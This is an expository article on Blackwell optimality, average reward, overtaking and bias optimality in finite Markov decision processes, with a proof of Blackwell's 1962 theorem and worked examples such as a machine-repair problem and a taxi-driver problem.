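# Blackwell optimality and sensitive discount criteria in Markov decision processes

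## Background: Markov decision processes, discounting and average reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent sees the state of a system, picks an action and gets a reward, and the system then moves to a random next state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Blackwell optimality and the sensitive discount criteria are standards for judging which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best when the process never ends and a reward in the far future counts as much as a reward today. The statistician David Blackwell introduced Blackwell optimality in 1962, and the operations researcher Arthur Veinott developed most of the other criteria over the next decade or so. The criteria are based on an easier problem, in which later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, and on what happens to the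 best policy as that difference shrinks to zero.

Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their handbook on MDPs, credit Richard Bellman with the systematic study of dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind most of the theory. They add that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since an MDP is a stochastic game with one player. Ronald Howard's 1960 book gave the policy iteration algorithm and prompted systematic work on MDPs.

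### States, policies and reward streams

An MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions, and the classical theory is mostly about this case. One example is a machine that is either working or broken. A working machine earns 6 a day and breaks overnight with probability 0.1. When it is broken, the owner can wait, which costs nothing and leaves it working the next morning with probability 0.5, or pay a mechanic 5, who is certain to have it working by then.

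A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, and it may involve randomising. A stationary policy picks the action from the current state alone, in the same way at every time. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that writers disagree on whether "stationary" rules out randomising, but here it does. The machine has two stationary policies, "wait" and "pay".

Once the owner commits to one of them, no choices remain and the system is an ordinary Markov chain, described completely by a transition matrix P and a reward vector r. The entry of P in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and r lists the reward in each state. With the working state listed first, waiting gives P the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and r = (6, 0). Paying gives P the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0), and r = (6, −5).

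The entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of moving between states in t steps, so the expected reward t steps after starting in state s is entry s of the vector Pᵗr. The sequence of these expected rewards is the policy's reward stream from s. If the machine starts out working, the stream is 6, 5.4, 5.16, 5.064, … for waiting and 6, 4.9, 5.01, 4.999, … for paying. For a policy that changes over time, the product of the successive transition matrices replaces Pᵗ (Jonsson 2020, *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*). Choosing between policies then means choosing between their reward streams. Because the streams contain only expected rewards, a sure reward of 5 is equivalent to a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 throughout the theory, which therefore does not account for attitudes to risk.

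### Discounted value

With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead has weight βᵗ. The discounted value of a stationary policy is the vector

v = r + βPr + β²P²r + … = (I − βP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves the second equality in a couple of lines. Multiply I − βP by the sum I + βP + … + βⁿPⁿ, and everything cancels except I − βⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹, whose last term vanishes as n grows. At β = 0.9 a working machine is worth 51.56 under waiting and 50.92 under paying, and a broken one 42.19 against 40.83. Waiting wins from either state.

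For any fixed β below one, every finite MDP has a stationary policy that is at least as good from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the whole history. Neyman's proof starts with any guess at the value of each state. It then replaces each state's guess with the most the agent could get by taking one action, collecting the reward and then receiving β times the guessed value of the next state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d, their replacements differ by at most βd, so repeating the step converges to the same values from any initial guess. The optimal policy takes an action in each state that attains the maximum for these values.

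The discount factor corresponds to an interest rate ρ = (1 − β)/β, so that β = 1/(1 + ρ). A β of 0.95 means an interest rate of about 5.3 per cent per step, and ρ is near zero when β is near one. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish problems in which β describes something real from those in which it is a convenience. It may represent the time value of money or the risk that the process will end. If the process stops with probability 1 − β at each step, whatever the agent does, then the expected undiscounted total up to the end is exactly the discounted value. When β has no such meaning, someone has to choose its value, and the choice can determine which policy is optimal. For example, given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later, an agent with β = 0.93 takes the first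 and an agent with β = 0.94 waits for the second.

Blackwell called the case β = 1 "substantially more difficult" in the abstract of his 1962 paper, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces. Both policies for the machine earn about 5 a day for ever, so both totals are infinite and can't be used to compare the policies. Other totals fail to converge. For example, the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … have running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The proof that an optimal policy exists also fails, because two guesses that differ by d may still differ by d after the replacement.

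### Average reward

Howard's response was to look at how fast the total grows. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, the limit of (u₀ + u₁ + … + u_{T−1})/T as the horizon T increases, where u₀, u₁, … is the reward stream. For a stationary policy the gain is the vector

g = P∗r, where P∗ = lim (I + P + … + Pᵀ⁻¹)/T.

Entry (s, s′) of P∗ is the expected long-run fraction of time that a process started in s spends in s′. Under the waiting policy, both rows of P∗ are (5/6, 1/6), so the machine works five days in six on average, and the gain is 5/6 × 6 = 5.

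The definition of P∗ needs averaging because the powers of P may not converge. If a system alternates between two states, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, the powers of P alternate between two matrices and the reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has no limit. The survey *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that the powers converge if the chain is aperiodic, meaning that it has no such fixed cycle, while the averages converge for every stationary policy of a finite MDP. The limit matrix also satisfies P∗P = PP∗ = P∗, as *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states in its preliminaries. It follows that Pg = g, which means that the expected gain from the next state equals the gain from the current one.

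The chain's structure determines whether the gain can depend on the starting state. An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy has a single set of states that it keeps returning to, plus perhaps some states that it eventually leaves permanently. All rows of P∗ are then equal, so a policy has the same gain from every starting state. The machine is unichain. In a multichain MDP, some policy has two or more such sets, and an early action can leave the agent permanently in a set with a lower gain.

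### Two ways to average a sequence

The limit of the averages of the first T terms is the Cesàro limit of a sequence. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … these averages run 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, … and tend to 1/2. The Abel limit reaches a typical value by discounting instead. Give the term at time t the weight (1 − β)βᵗ, add up, and let β approach one. The weights sum to one, so the result is still an average, but one whose weights fade gradually where the Cesàro average stops dead at T. On the same sequence it gives

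(1 − β)(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 − β²) = 1/(1 + β),

which also tends to 1/2.

*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) states that, for any sequence bounded above or below, the lower Cesàro limit is at most the lower Abel limit, which is at most the upper Abel limit, which is at most the upper Cesàro limit. So if the Cesàro limit of such a sequence exists, the Abel limit also exists and equals it. An unbounded sequence can have an Abel limit but no Cesàro limit. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Their averages alternate between 0 and roughly 1/2, so there is no Cesàro limit, but a formula in *Sums and averages* (2010) gives an Abel limit of 1/4.

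In a finite MDP, rewards are bounded and stationary policies do not cause this problem, so the gain is both the long-run average reward and the limit of (1 − β)v as β approaches one. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that this limit holds for every finite chain, including periodic and multichain ones. At β = 0.99, the discounted value of a working machine under waiting is 501.66, so (1 − β)v is about 5.02, close to the gain of 5.

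### What the gain leaves out

Now consider a starting state with two actions. One pays 1,000 and the other pays 0, and both lead to a state that pays 1 for ever. The reward streams are

1,000, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, ….

After T steps the averages are 1 + 999/T and 1 − 1/T. After a million steps they are 1.000999 and 0.999999, and in the limit both are 1. The two policies therefore have the same gain, and an agent who cares only about gain has no reason to pick up the 1,000, or even a billion. Rescaled discounting loses the same information as β tends to one, since the difference between the two values, 1,000(1 − β), tends to zero. Without the rescaling, the first stream is worth exactly 1,000 more than the second at every β.

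According to Jonsson, the standard criticism of average reward is that improvements in any finite number of periods have no effect on it. Boone and Tuynman (2025) describe gain optimality as often "too asymptotic". The criticism is fair, but it is no reason to discard the gain. If a policy with a gain of 1.01 starts 1,000 behind a policy with a gain of 1, it catches up in 100,000 steps, and its lead then grows without limit. An agent that does not discount therefore has to compare policies by gain first. The problem arises when policies have equal gain, because the criterion then ranks them equally even if one earns more in the early periods.

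Neyman's chapter shows that for every finite MDP there are a stationary policy and a constant C such that the policy's cumulative expected reward is never more than C below that of any other policy, at any horizon. This policy therefore achieves the maximum gain, and any other policy with the same gain can exceed its total expected reward only by a bounded amount.

The policies being compared include some whose long-run average reward does not exist. In one of Neyman's examples, a coin toss selects one of two complementary schedules, each of which gives rewards of 1 and 0 in alternating blocks that end at successive factorials. Each block is so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that the running average keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, although the expected reward at every step from the second on is 1/2. Such policies make average reward harder to define, but in a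 finite MDP they never achieve a higher average reward than the best stationary policy.

### Overtaking

Economists faced the problem of infinite totals before Blackwell did. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and avoided an infinite sum by minimising the total shortfall from "Bliss", the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that even this total can diverge. Growth theorists of the 1960s found a way to compare plans without a total. The Encyclopedia credits Tjalling Koopmans and Christian von Weizsäcker, both in 1965, while the History of Economic Thought Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* names von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, with a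 later refinement by David Gale. In an MDP, let D(T) be a policy's cumulative expected reward over the first T steps minus that of a rival. The policy is overtaking optimal if, against every rival and from every starting state, the lower limit of D(T) as T grows is at least zero, so it may trail a rival only by an amount that shrinks to zero. Von Weizsäcker's slightly stricter condition required D(T) to be at least zero from some horizon onwards.

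For the two streams above, D(T) is 1,000 at every horizon, so the agent who takes the money does better under the overtaking criterion. The machine is a less obvious case. Paying the mechanic keeps it working ten days in eleven, and the gain is (10 × 6 − 5)/11 = 5, the same as for waiting. From a working machine, waiting leads by 0, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.715 over the first four horizons. From a broken machine, the lead starts at 5, then falls to 2 and 1.3. In both cases it settles near 0.76, which is the total advantage of waiting over the infinite future.

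Ramsey's device also carries over, with the gain subtracted from every reward in place of Bliss. The sum of what is left is the bias, which became the basis of a criterion in its own right later in the 1960s. But D(T) can alternate in sign forever, which does not happen in the machine example, and some finite MDPs have no overtaking-optimal policy. Since average reward is also too coarse, Blackwell and those who followed needed a way to rank policies of equal gain, without discounting, that always leaves a best one. Blackwell's approach was to keep the discount factor but let it approach one, and to look for a single policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to one.

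## Blackwell's theorem of 1962: one policy for every discount factor near one

Ronald Howard's 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, solved the discounted problem with policy iteration. The method starts from any stationary policy and finds its discounted value by solving the linear equations v = r + βPv. It then checks, in each state, whether another action would do better if the agent took it once and then went back to the old policy. If so, the new policy always takes that action in that state. The process repeats until no such action is left.

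For the machine with β = 0.9, suppose the owner starts with the policy of always paying the mechanic. A working machine is then worth 50.92 and a broken one 40.83. Waiting once with a broken machine and paying every time after that raises its value to 0.9 × (0.5 × 50.92 + 0.5 × 40.83) = 41.28, so the owner switches to waiting. The values rise to 51.56 and 42.19. Paying once would now give −5 + 0.9 × 51.56 = 41.41, which is less than 42.19, so the method stops and waiting is optimal.

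Two facts explain why this works, and Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, restates both from Blackwell. If using a rule once improves on a policy, using it forever also improves on that policy, and a policy is optimal if no one-step change improves it. Ogawara derives from these that if any optimal policy begins with a certain rule, using that rule forever is also optimal. It is therefore enough to search the stationary policies.

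The third fact fails for average reward. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. A policy that chooses the action with reward 0 on the first day and the other action every day after that has an average reward of 1, the highest possible, but repeating its first action every day gives an average of 0.

Howard also had a version of policy iteration for average reward. Blackwell's paper, "Discrete Dynamic Programming" (1962), instead treated β = 1 as a limiting case of β below one. In the abstract, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, Blackwell described the results as "slightly beyond those of Howard, though still not complete" and the method as "rather simpler than Howard's". This undersells the main theorem, which is that every finite MDP has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy. A policy is Blackwell optimal (Blackwell just called it "optimal") if, for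 some β₀ below one, it is discount optimal from every starting state for every β between β₀ and one.

It was already clear that each β has an optimal policy, but not that these policies stop changing as β approaches 1. The best policy might have changed at 0.9, again at 0.99, again at 0.999 and so on, in which case no single policy would be optimal for every β near 1.

### An example with one switch

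Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A yields the stream 3, 1, 1, 1, … and action B yields 0, 2, 2, 2, …. Their discounted values are

A: 3 + β/(1 − β)  B: 2β/(1 − β).

At β = 0.5, A is worth 4 and B is worth 2. At β = 0.9, A is worth 12 and B is worth 18. The lead of B over A is

β/(1 − β) − 3 = (4β − 3)/(1 − β),

which is negative below β = 3/4, zero at 3/4 (where both are worth 6) and positive from there on. B is therefore Blackwell optimal and A is not.

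The theorem does not establish how close to one β has to be. If A's first reward were 1,000 instead of 3, the switch would come at 1,000/1,001, about 0.999, and a bigger first reward would move it even closer to one. Bounds that depend on the problem's data came only decades later.

### The proof

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) remark in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the proof is not well known, and they give its steps, following Martin Puterman's textbook. The proof uses only school algebra and a few basic facts about determinants.

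**The value is a ratio of polynomials.** The value of a stationary policy solves (I − βP)v = r. Cramer's rule gives each entry of the solution as one determinant divided by another. The bottom one is the determinant of I − βP, and the top one is the determinant of the same matrix with one column replaced by r. Every entry of these matrices is either a constant or a linear function of β, so both determinants are polynomials in β. For a working machine the values come out as

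waiting: (6 − 3β) / ((1 − β)(1 − 0.4β))
paying: (6 − 0.5β) / ((1 − β)(1 + 0.1β)).

The bottom is never zero for β from 0 up to one, because I − βP has an inverse for all of those β.

**Two values agree everywhere or at finitely many points.** The difference between two ratios of polynomials is another ratio of polynomials. Its zeros are the zeros of its top, which is a polynomial, so there are finitely many unless the difference is zero throughout. With N states, the top of each value has degree at most N − 1 and the bottom at most N, which allows the difference at most 2N − 1 zeros. For the working machine, the lead of waiting over paying simplifies to

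0.5β / ((1 − 0.4β)(1 + 0.1β)),

whose only zero is at β = 0. From a broken machine the lead is (5 − 4.5β) over the same bottom, which has no zero below one. Waiting is therefore optimal at every β, and this MDP never switches at all.

**No difference changes sign once the discount factor is close enough to one.** The difference in value between two stationary policies from a given starting state is continuous in the discount factor, so it can change sign only at a zero. For each pair of policies and each starting state where the difference is not identically zero, take its largest zero below one, if it has one. Let β̄ be the largest of these zeros. There are finitely many stationary policies and states, so β̄ is the maximum of a finite list of numbers below one and is itself below one.

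**A stationary policy that is optimal at one β between β̄ and one is optimal at all of them.** Choose any such β, and let π be a stationary policy that is optimal there. From any starting state, the value of π minus the value of any other stationary policy is positive or zero at this β. If the difference is positive, it stays positive for every β between β̄ and one, because it has no zeros there. If it is zero, it must be zero at every β, because otherwise it would have no zeros between β̄ and one. So π is at least as good as every stationary policy at every β in this range. At each of those β, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, and π is at least as good as that one, so π is also optimal, which proves the theorem.

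### What the finiteness assumptions do

*Blackwell Optimality*, a chapter of lecture notes from Brown University, has a shorter proof by contradiction in which the assumptions are easier to see. For any sequence of discount factors rising to one, each factor has an optimal stationary policy. There are only finitely many stationary policies, so one of them, u, is optimal infinitely often. If u also failed to be optimal along another sequence rising to one, each failure would involve some starting state and some better policy. Since there are finitely many states and policies, the same state and the same better policy would occur together in infinitely many failures. The difference in value between u and that policy, starting from that state, would then have infinitely many zeros as a function of the discount factor, which is impossible for a nonzero ratio of polynomials.

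With infinitely many states, there is no ordinary determinant to expand, so the value is still a power series in β but need not be a ratio of polynomials. The difference between two policies' values can then change sign infinitely often as β approaches one. A Blackwell-optimal policy can still exist, however. Brown University's notes include an example from J. Michael Harrison in which two classes of customers queue for one server and the queue can grow without limit. If the server can keep up with arrivals, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to serve the more lucrative class whenever any of its customers are waiting, and the other class when none are.

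With infinitely many actions, there may be no policy optimal for every discount factor near one, even when there is only one state. *A Note on Undiscounted Dynamic Programming* (Maitra, 1966) gives an example with actions 1, 2, 3, …, where action i pays 1 − 1/i. Each action pays less than the next, so no stationary policy is optimal for average reward. Taking action n on day n is optimal for this criterion, because it gives an average of 1, the highest possible. But for any discount factor β, no policy is optimal, stationary or not.

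A slightly richer example has an optimal action at every β and still no Blackwell-optimal policy. Let action n pay 1/n and lead, with probability 1 − 1/n², to a state that pays 1 for ever, and otherwise to a state that pays nothing. Its value is

1/n + (1 − 1/n²) β/(1 − β).

Increasing n lowers the first reward but makes the future safer. The optimal n is close to 2β/(1 − β), which is 18 at β = 0.9 and 198 at β = 0.99. Although there are only three states and every value is a ratio of polynomials, the optimal n keeps increasing as β approaches one.

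Maitra proved part of the theorem for this case. Given any finite list of stationary policies, there is one stationary policy that is at least as good as all of them, from every state, for all β near enough to one. In each state it takes the action chosen by a listed policy whose discounted return from that state is the highest on the list for all β near enough to one. Suppose that for each state we choose a policy whose gain from that state is within ε of the best available. Combining these policies in the same way gives a single stationary policy whose gain is within ε of the best from every state.

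The proof also relies on stationary policies being enough at each fixed β, which holds for every finite MDP with expected rewards but can fail when the agent is sensitive to risk. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) replace the expected total of the discounted rewards, E[S], with (1/γ) ln E[exp(γS)], where γ sets the agent's attitude to risk. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so n steps ahead the agent behaves as if γ were γβⁿ, which is closer to risk-neutral. The best action in a given state can then depend on the time. Even a finite model has infinitely many time-dependent policies, so the last zero over all pairs may no longer be below one.

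Pitera and Stettner give a replacement for models where every transition has positive probability. For any step n, if β is close enough to one, the rule that the discount-optimal policy uses at step n is optimal for the risk-sensitive average when used at every step. How close β must be can depend on n, so this result is much weaker than Blackwell's.

### Finitely many intervals

As β rises from 0, the optimal policy needs to change only at the zeros, where two policies tie, so [0, 1) splits into finitely many intervals, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, credit this result to Blackwell and to Richard Smallwood. Because people often do not know the discount factor precisely, Smallwood's *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (1966) gave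 a procedure for finding the β at which two policies are equally good, and then for mapping which policy is best on each interval.

Hordijk and colleagues draw such a map for a problem from Howard's book. A taxi driver works in three towns and in each can either cruise for passengers or go to a cab stand. This version omits a third option that Howard allowed in two of the towns. The optimal policies are as follows.

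| Discount factor | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | cruise | cruise | cruise |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | cruise | stand | cruise |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | cruise | stand | stand |
| 0.79 to 1 | stand | stand | stand |

Cruising pays more immediately in every town: 8 against 2.75 for the stand in town 1, 16 against 15 in town 2, and 7 against 4 in town 3. But a driver who uses the stand has at least a three-in-four chance of being next in town 2, where earnings are highest. As the discount factor rises, the stand becomes the better choice in more towns. The last to switch is town 1, where using the stand gives up the most immediate income.

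The proof allows for many more policy changes than actually occur. This problem has eight stationary policies, which form 28 pairs. For each pair and each of the three starting towns, the difference in value has up to five zeros, which gives 420 possible switching points, but only three occur.

Going to the stand everywhere is Blackwell optimal, but a driver who solved the problem at β = 0.75, which may look reasonably high, would not find this policy. A Blackwell-optimal policy is discount optimal at every β near one, but a policy that is discount optimal at one particular β need not be Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik complain that people often overlook this distinction. At the boundary, both kinds of policy are optimal. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) proves this for the Blackwell threshold in general, using the same fact about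 values that agree infinitely often.

Smallwood's method covers any range of β that ends below one, so according to Hordijk and colleagues it cannot identify a Blackwell-optimal policy. Their method can, because it calculates with functions of the interest rate ρ instead of numbers. They count a ratio of polynomials as positive if it is positive for every ρ close enough to zero. Under this rule any two values can be compared, and the usual linear programming method for discounted problems works almost unchanged.

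### The value close to β = 1

Blackwell's other tool was an expansion of the value. For every stationary policy,

v = g/(1 − β) + h + e(β),

where g is the gain, h is a constant vector and e(β) vanishes as β approaches one.

MIT's *Relationship between Discounted and Average-Cost Problems* (2004), a lecture handout, derives it from the same ratios of polynomials. Each entry of (1 − β)(I − βP)⁻¹ is a weighted average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. A ratio of polynomials that stays bounded as β approaches one has a finite limit there, and also a Taylor expansion around β = 1. The limit is P∗, the matrix of long-run fractions of time. Dividing the expansion by 1 − β gives

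(I − βP)⁻¹ = P∗/(1 − β) + H + a vanishing term, where H = (I − P + P∗)⁻¹ − P∗.

Multiplying by r then gives g = P∗r and h = Hr. The matrix H is the sum of the differences Pᵗ − P∗ over all t, with discounting to make the sum converge where it would otherwise oscillate. So h is the sum of the differences between each expected reward and the gain, which is the bias.

For the two actions with the switch at 3/4, the expansion is exact, with nothing left over:

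A: 1/(1 − β) + 2  B: 2/(1 − β) − 2.

A's constant is 4 higher than B's, but its gain is 1 lower. The gain is multiplied by 1/(1 − β), which exceeds 4 when β is above 3/4, so B's advantage in gain then outweighs A's advantage in the constant. For the machine, both policies have a gain of 5, so the first terms cancel. The constants for a working machine are 1.67 under waiting and 0.91 under paying, and their difference of 0.76 is the lead that the cumulative rewards approached. Veinott and others later expanded the vanishing term as a full series in powers of ρ.

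### Maximal gain is necessary but not sufficient

A Blackwell-optimal policy π always has maximal gain. Its value is at least as high as that of any other stationary policy at every β near one. If both values are multiplied by 1 − β, the constants and the vanishing terms disappear as β approaches one and only the gains remain, so the gain of π is at least that of the other policy.

A policy that changes over time may not have a gain, since its average reward can oscillate forever. But the lower Cesàro limit of a bounded reward stream is at most its lower Abel limit. The lower limit of the policy's average reward is therefore at most the lower limit of (1 − β) times its discounted value as β approaches 1, and this is at most the gain of π.

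The reverse does not hold. In the earlier choice between 1,000 and 0 on the first step, taking the 0 has maximal gain but is not discount optimal for any discount factor. Paying the mechanic is a less artificial example, since it has the same gain as waiting but is worth less at every β above 0.

In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman describe a warehouse manager who has found several restocking rules that all achieve the lowest possible long-run average cost and needs another criterion to choose among them.

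### Nearly optimal policies

Blackwell also defined a weaker standard, which Sladký (1974) reports in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*. A policy is "nearly optimal" if the gap between its discounted value and the optimal discounted value tends to zero as β approaches one, even if the policy is not optimal at any β.

The expansion shows what the standard demands of a stationary policy. Write g∗ and h∗ for the gain and constant of a Blackwell-optimal policy. The gap is

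(g∗ − g)/(1 − β) + (h∗ − h) + a vanishing term.

If the gains differ, the first part grows without limit. If the gains are equal but the constants differ, the gap converges to h∗ − h. So a stationary policy is nearly optimal exactly when it matches a Blackwell-optimal policy in both gain and constant; the vanishing term does not matter. Paying the mechanic is not nearly optimal, because its gap converges to 0.76.

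Near optimality does not rule out delay. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives the same reward one step later, with no further rewards in either case. Their values are 1 and β, and the gap of 1 − β tends to zero as β tends to one. Both actions are nearly optimal, but only the first is Blackwell optimal. The same is true if the second action's reward arrives after a thousand steps. Its value is then β¹⁰⁰⁰, which is only about 0.37 at β = 0.999 but still tends to one. An agent that required only near optimality would accept any fixed delay in getting the reward, but would never give it up.

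Sladký describes Blackwell's existence proof as nonconstructive. In principle one could list every stationary policy and compute every zero, but 20 states with ten actions each give 10²⁰ policies. Blackwell had an algorithm for finding nearly optimal policies, but it worked only in special cases. Veinott found the general form.

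## Average overtaking and bias optimality, 1965 to 1970

Near optimality was the weaker of Blackwell's two standards, but it was easier to compute and makes sense even to someone who never discounts. Between 1965 and 1970, several researchers arrived at the same standard by studying total rewards over long finite horizons.

### Long finite horizons

Jonsson adapts a small example from work that Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller published in 1968. An agent chooses once between two actions, and nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. The reward streams are

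first action: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
second action: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

where c is a fixed number. The second stream is the first one delayed by a step, with a payment of c to fill the gap.

Suppose that c lies between 0 and 2 and that the process will stop after T steps. If T is odd, the first action earns T + 1 and the second earns T − 1 + c, so the first is better by 2 − c. If T is even, the first earns T and the second earns T + c, so the second is better by c. The best action therefore depends on whether T is odd or even, however large T is.

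Barry Brown, in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming* (1965), looked for policies that earn the highest expected total reward over n steps, for every n and every starting state. The actions such a policy takes depend on how many steps are left. With one step left, it takes the action with the highest reward. With n + 1 steps left, it maximises the reward now plus the best expected n-step total from the next state. The rule for choosing actions may never stop changing as n grows. Brown found an example in which the only optimal policy alternates between two rules for ever. Jonsson's two actions produce the same alternation.

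The irregularity makes little difference to the total reward. Brown showed that the best n-step total divided by n converges to the gain, and that the total minus n times the gain settles into a repeating cycle. In the example, the gain is 1, and the best total exceeds n by 1 when n is odd and by c when n is even. Brown also proved, as Neyman's chapter does, that some stationary policy stays within a fixed constant of the best total at every horizon. In the example, always choosing the first action matches the best total at odd horizons and falls short by c at even ones. A policy whose choices eventually repeat as the number of steps left grows can come within any chosen distance of the best total. Brown left open whether the optimal policies themselves always repeat eventually.

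For an agent with no end date, the lead D(T) of the first action over the second alternates forever between 2 − c and −c. The first action is overtaking optimal if c is 0 or less, and the second is if c is 2 or more. If c is strictly between 0 and 2, neither action is overtaking optimal.

### Averaging the lead

Veinott (1966), in *On Finding Optimal Policies in Discrete Dynamic Programming with No Discounting*, dealt with the oscillation by averaging over horizons. A policy is average overtaking optimal if, against every rival and from every starting state,

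lim inf (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T))/T ≥ 0 as T grows.

In the example, the average lead tends to 1 − c, so the first action is better when c is below 1, the second is better when c is above 1, and both are optimal when c = 1. This threshold is sensible because a one-step delay in a stream that averages 1 per step loses 1 on average, so a payment of 1 is fair compensation. This idea later became an axiom about preferences.

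Discounting gives nearly the same answer. The discounted values are 2/(1 − β²) and c + 2β/(1 − β²), so the lead of the first action is

2/(1 + β) − c,

which tends to 1 − c as β approaches one. With c = 1.05, the lead is zero at β = 2/1.05 − 1, or about 0.905. An agent with a lower discount factor takes the first action and an agent with a higher one takes the second, which averaging also favours.

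At c = 1 the two approaches give different results. The first action's discounted lead is (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is positive for every β below one, so only that action is Blackwell optimal. But the lead shrinks to zero as β approaches one, already falling to 0.005 at β = 0.99, and the two actions tie under averaging. Veinott's later, higher-order criteria could detect such differences.

| c | Overtaking optimal | Average overtaking optimal | Blackwell optimal |
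|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | neither | first | first |
| 1 | neither | both | first |
| 1.05 | neither | second | second |
| 2.5 | second | second | second |

Apart from ties, the last two columns agree, and there is a general reason. Let d₀, d₁, d₂, … be the differences between two reward streams, step by step. Then the discounted lead is

d₀ + βd₁ + β²d₂ + … = (1 − β)(D(1) + βD(2) + β²D(3) + …).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the leads D(1), D(2), …, with gradually decreasing weights. Near optimality, now usually called 0-discount optimality, requires the lower limit of the discounted lead to be at least zero as β approaches one. It therefore uses the lower Abel limit of the leads, whereas Veinott's criterion uses the lower Cesàro limit.

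For two stationary policies, this makes no difference. Jonsson points out that the reward stream of a stationary policy in a finite MDP is a repeating sequence plus a remainder with a finite sum. If the gains are equal, the leads settle into a cycle, and both kinds of average converge to the mean over that cycle. If the gains differ, the policy with the higher gain is better under both criteria.

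Policies that change over time can produce much less regular leads, but Lippman (1969), in *Criterion Equivalence in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, proved that a policy in a finite MDP is still 0-discount optimal if and only if it is average overtaking optimal. Lippman used the older name "1-optimal" for 0-discount optimal. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, credits the result jointly to Denardo, Miller and Lippman. According to Jonsson, average overtaking optimality still implies 0-discount optimality in infinite models, but the converse can fail.

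### The bias

Both criteria can be expressed through a single vector. Take a stationary policy with transition matrix P, reward vector r and gain g. Subtract the gain from every expected reward and let

S(n) = (r − g) + P(r − g) + … + Pⁿ⁻¹(r − g)

be the running total after n steps. The bias is the Cesàro limit of these totals,

h = lim (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T))/T.

If the totals converge, h is their limit. h is also the constant term in Blackwell's expansion of the discounted value. A stationary policy is bias-optimal if it has maximal gain and, from every starting state, at least as much bias as any other stationary policy of maximal gain. By Blackwell's expansion, these are exactly the stationary policies that are 0-discount optimal.

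The running totals in Jonsson's example oscillate, so the bias has to be computed as their long-run average. Once the gain of 1 is subtracted, the first stream is 1, −1, 1, −1, …, with running totals 1, 0, 1, 0, … and a bias of 1/2. The second stream has running totals c − 1, c, c − 1, c, … and a bias of c − 1/2. The first bias minus the second is again 1 − c.

The bias satisfies the equation

g + h = r + Ph.

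Today's reward plus tomorrow's expected bias equals the gain plus today's bias. Applying the equation T times gives an exact formula for the cumulative expected reward over T steps:

total = Tg + h − Pᵀh.

The last term is the expected bias of the state at the horizon. If the chain is aperiodic, this term tends to P∗h, which is zero, so the total is T times the gain, plus the bias, plus a vanishing term. If the chain is periodic, Pᵀh can cycle forever, and only its long-run average is zero.

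### Why one needs a third equation

To find the best gain and bias without comparing every policy, one solves three equations in order. Write E for the expected value at the next state s′, given the current state s and action a. The equations, which hold in every state, are

gain equation: g(s) = max E[g(s′)]
bias equation: g(s) + h(s) = max { r(s, a) + E[h(s′)] }
third equation: h(s) + w(s) = max E[w(s′)].

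The gain equation maximizes over all actions, the bias equation over the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation, and the third equation over those that attain both earlier maxima. The quantity w serves only to choose among the remaining actions.

The example of the machine that breaks down shows why two equations are not enough. Waiting for the machine to recover and paying the mechanic have the same gain, so the gain equation doesn't eliminate either choice.

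The bias equation holds if a working machine is worth 10 more than a broken one. If we set the value of a broken machine to 0, waiting gives 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and paying gives −5 + 10 = 5. The two actions tie because paying raises the chance of a working machine from one half to one, which is worth 5, the same as the mechanic's charge.

Yet waiting ends up 0.76 ahead, because the owner pays the mechanic before getting the benefit. An owner who always pays therefore has, on average, more money tied up in the machine at any distant horizon. The machine is then working with probability 10/11 under paying and 5/6 under waiting, and 10 times the difference is 0.76.

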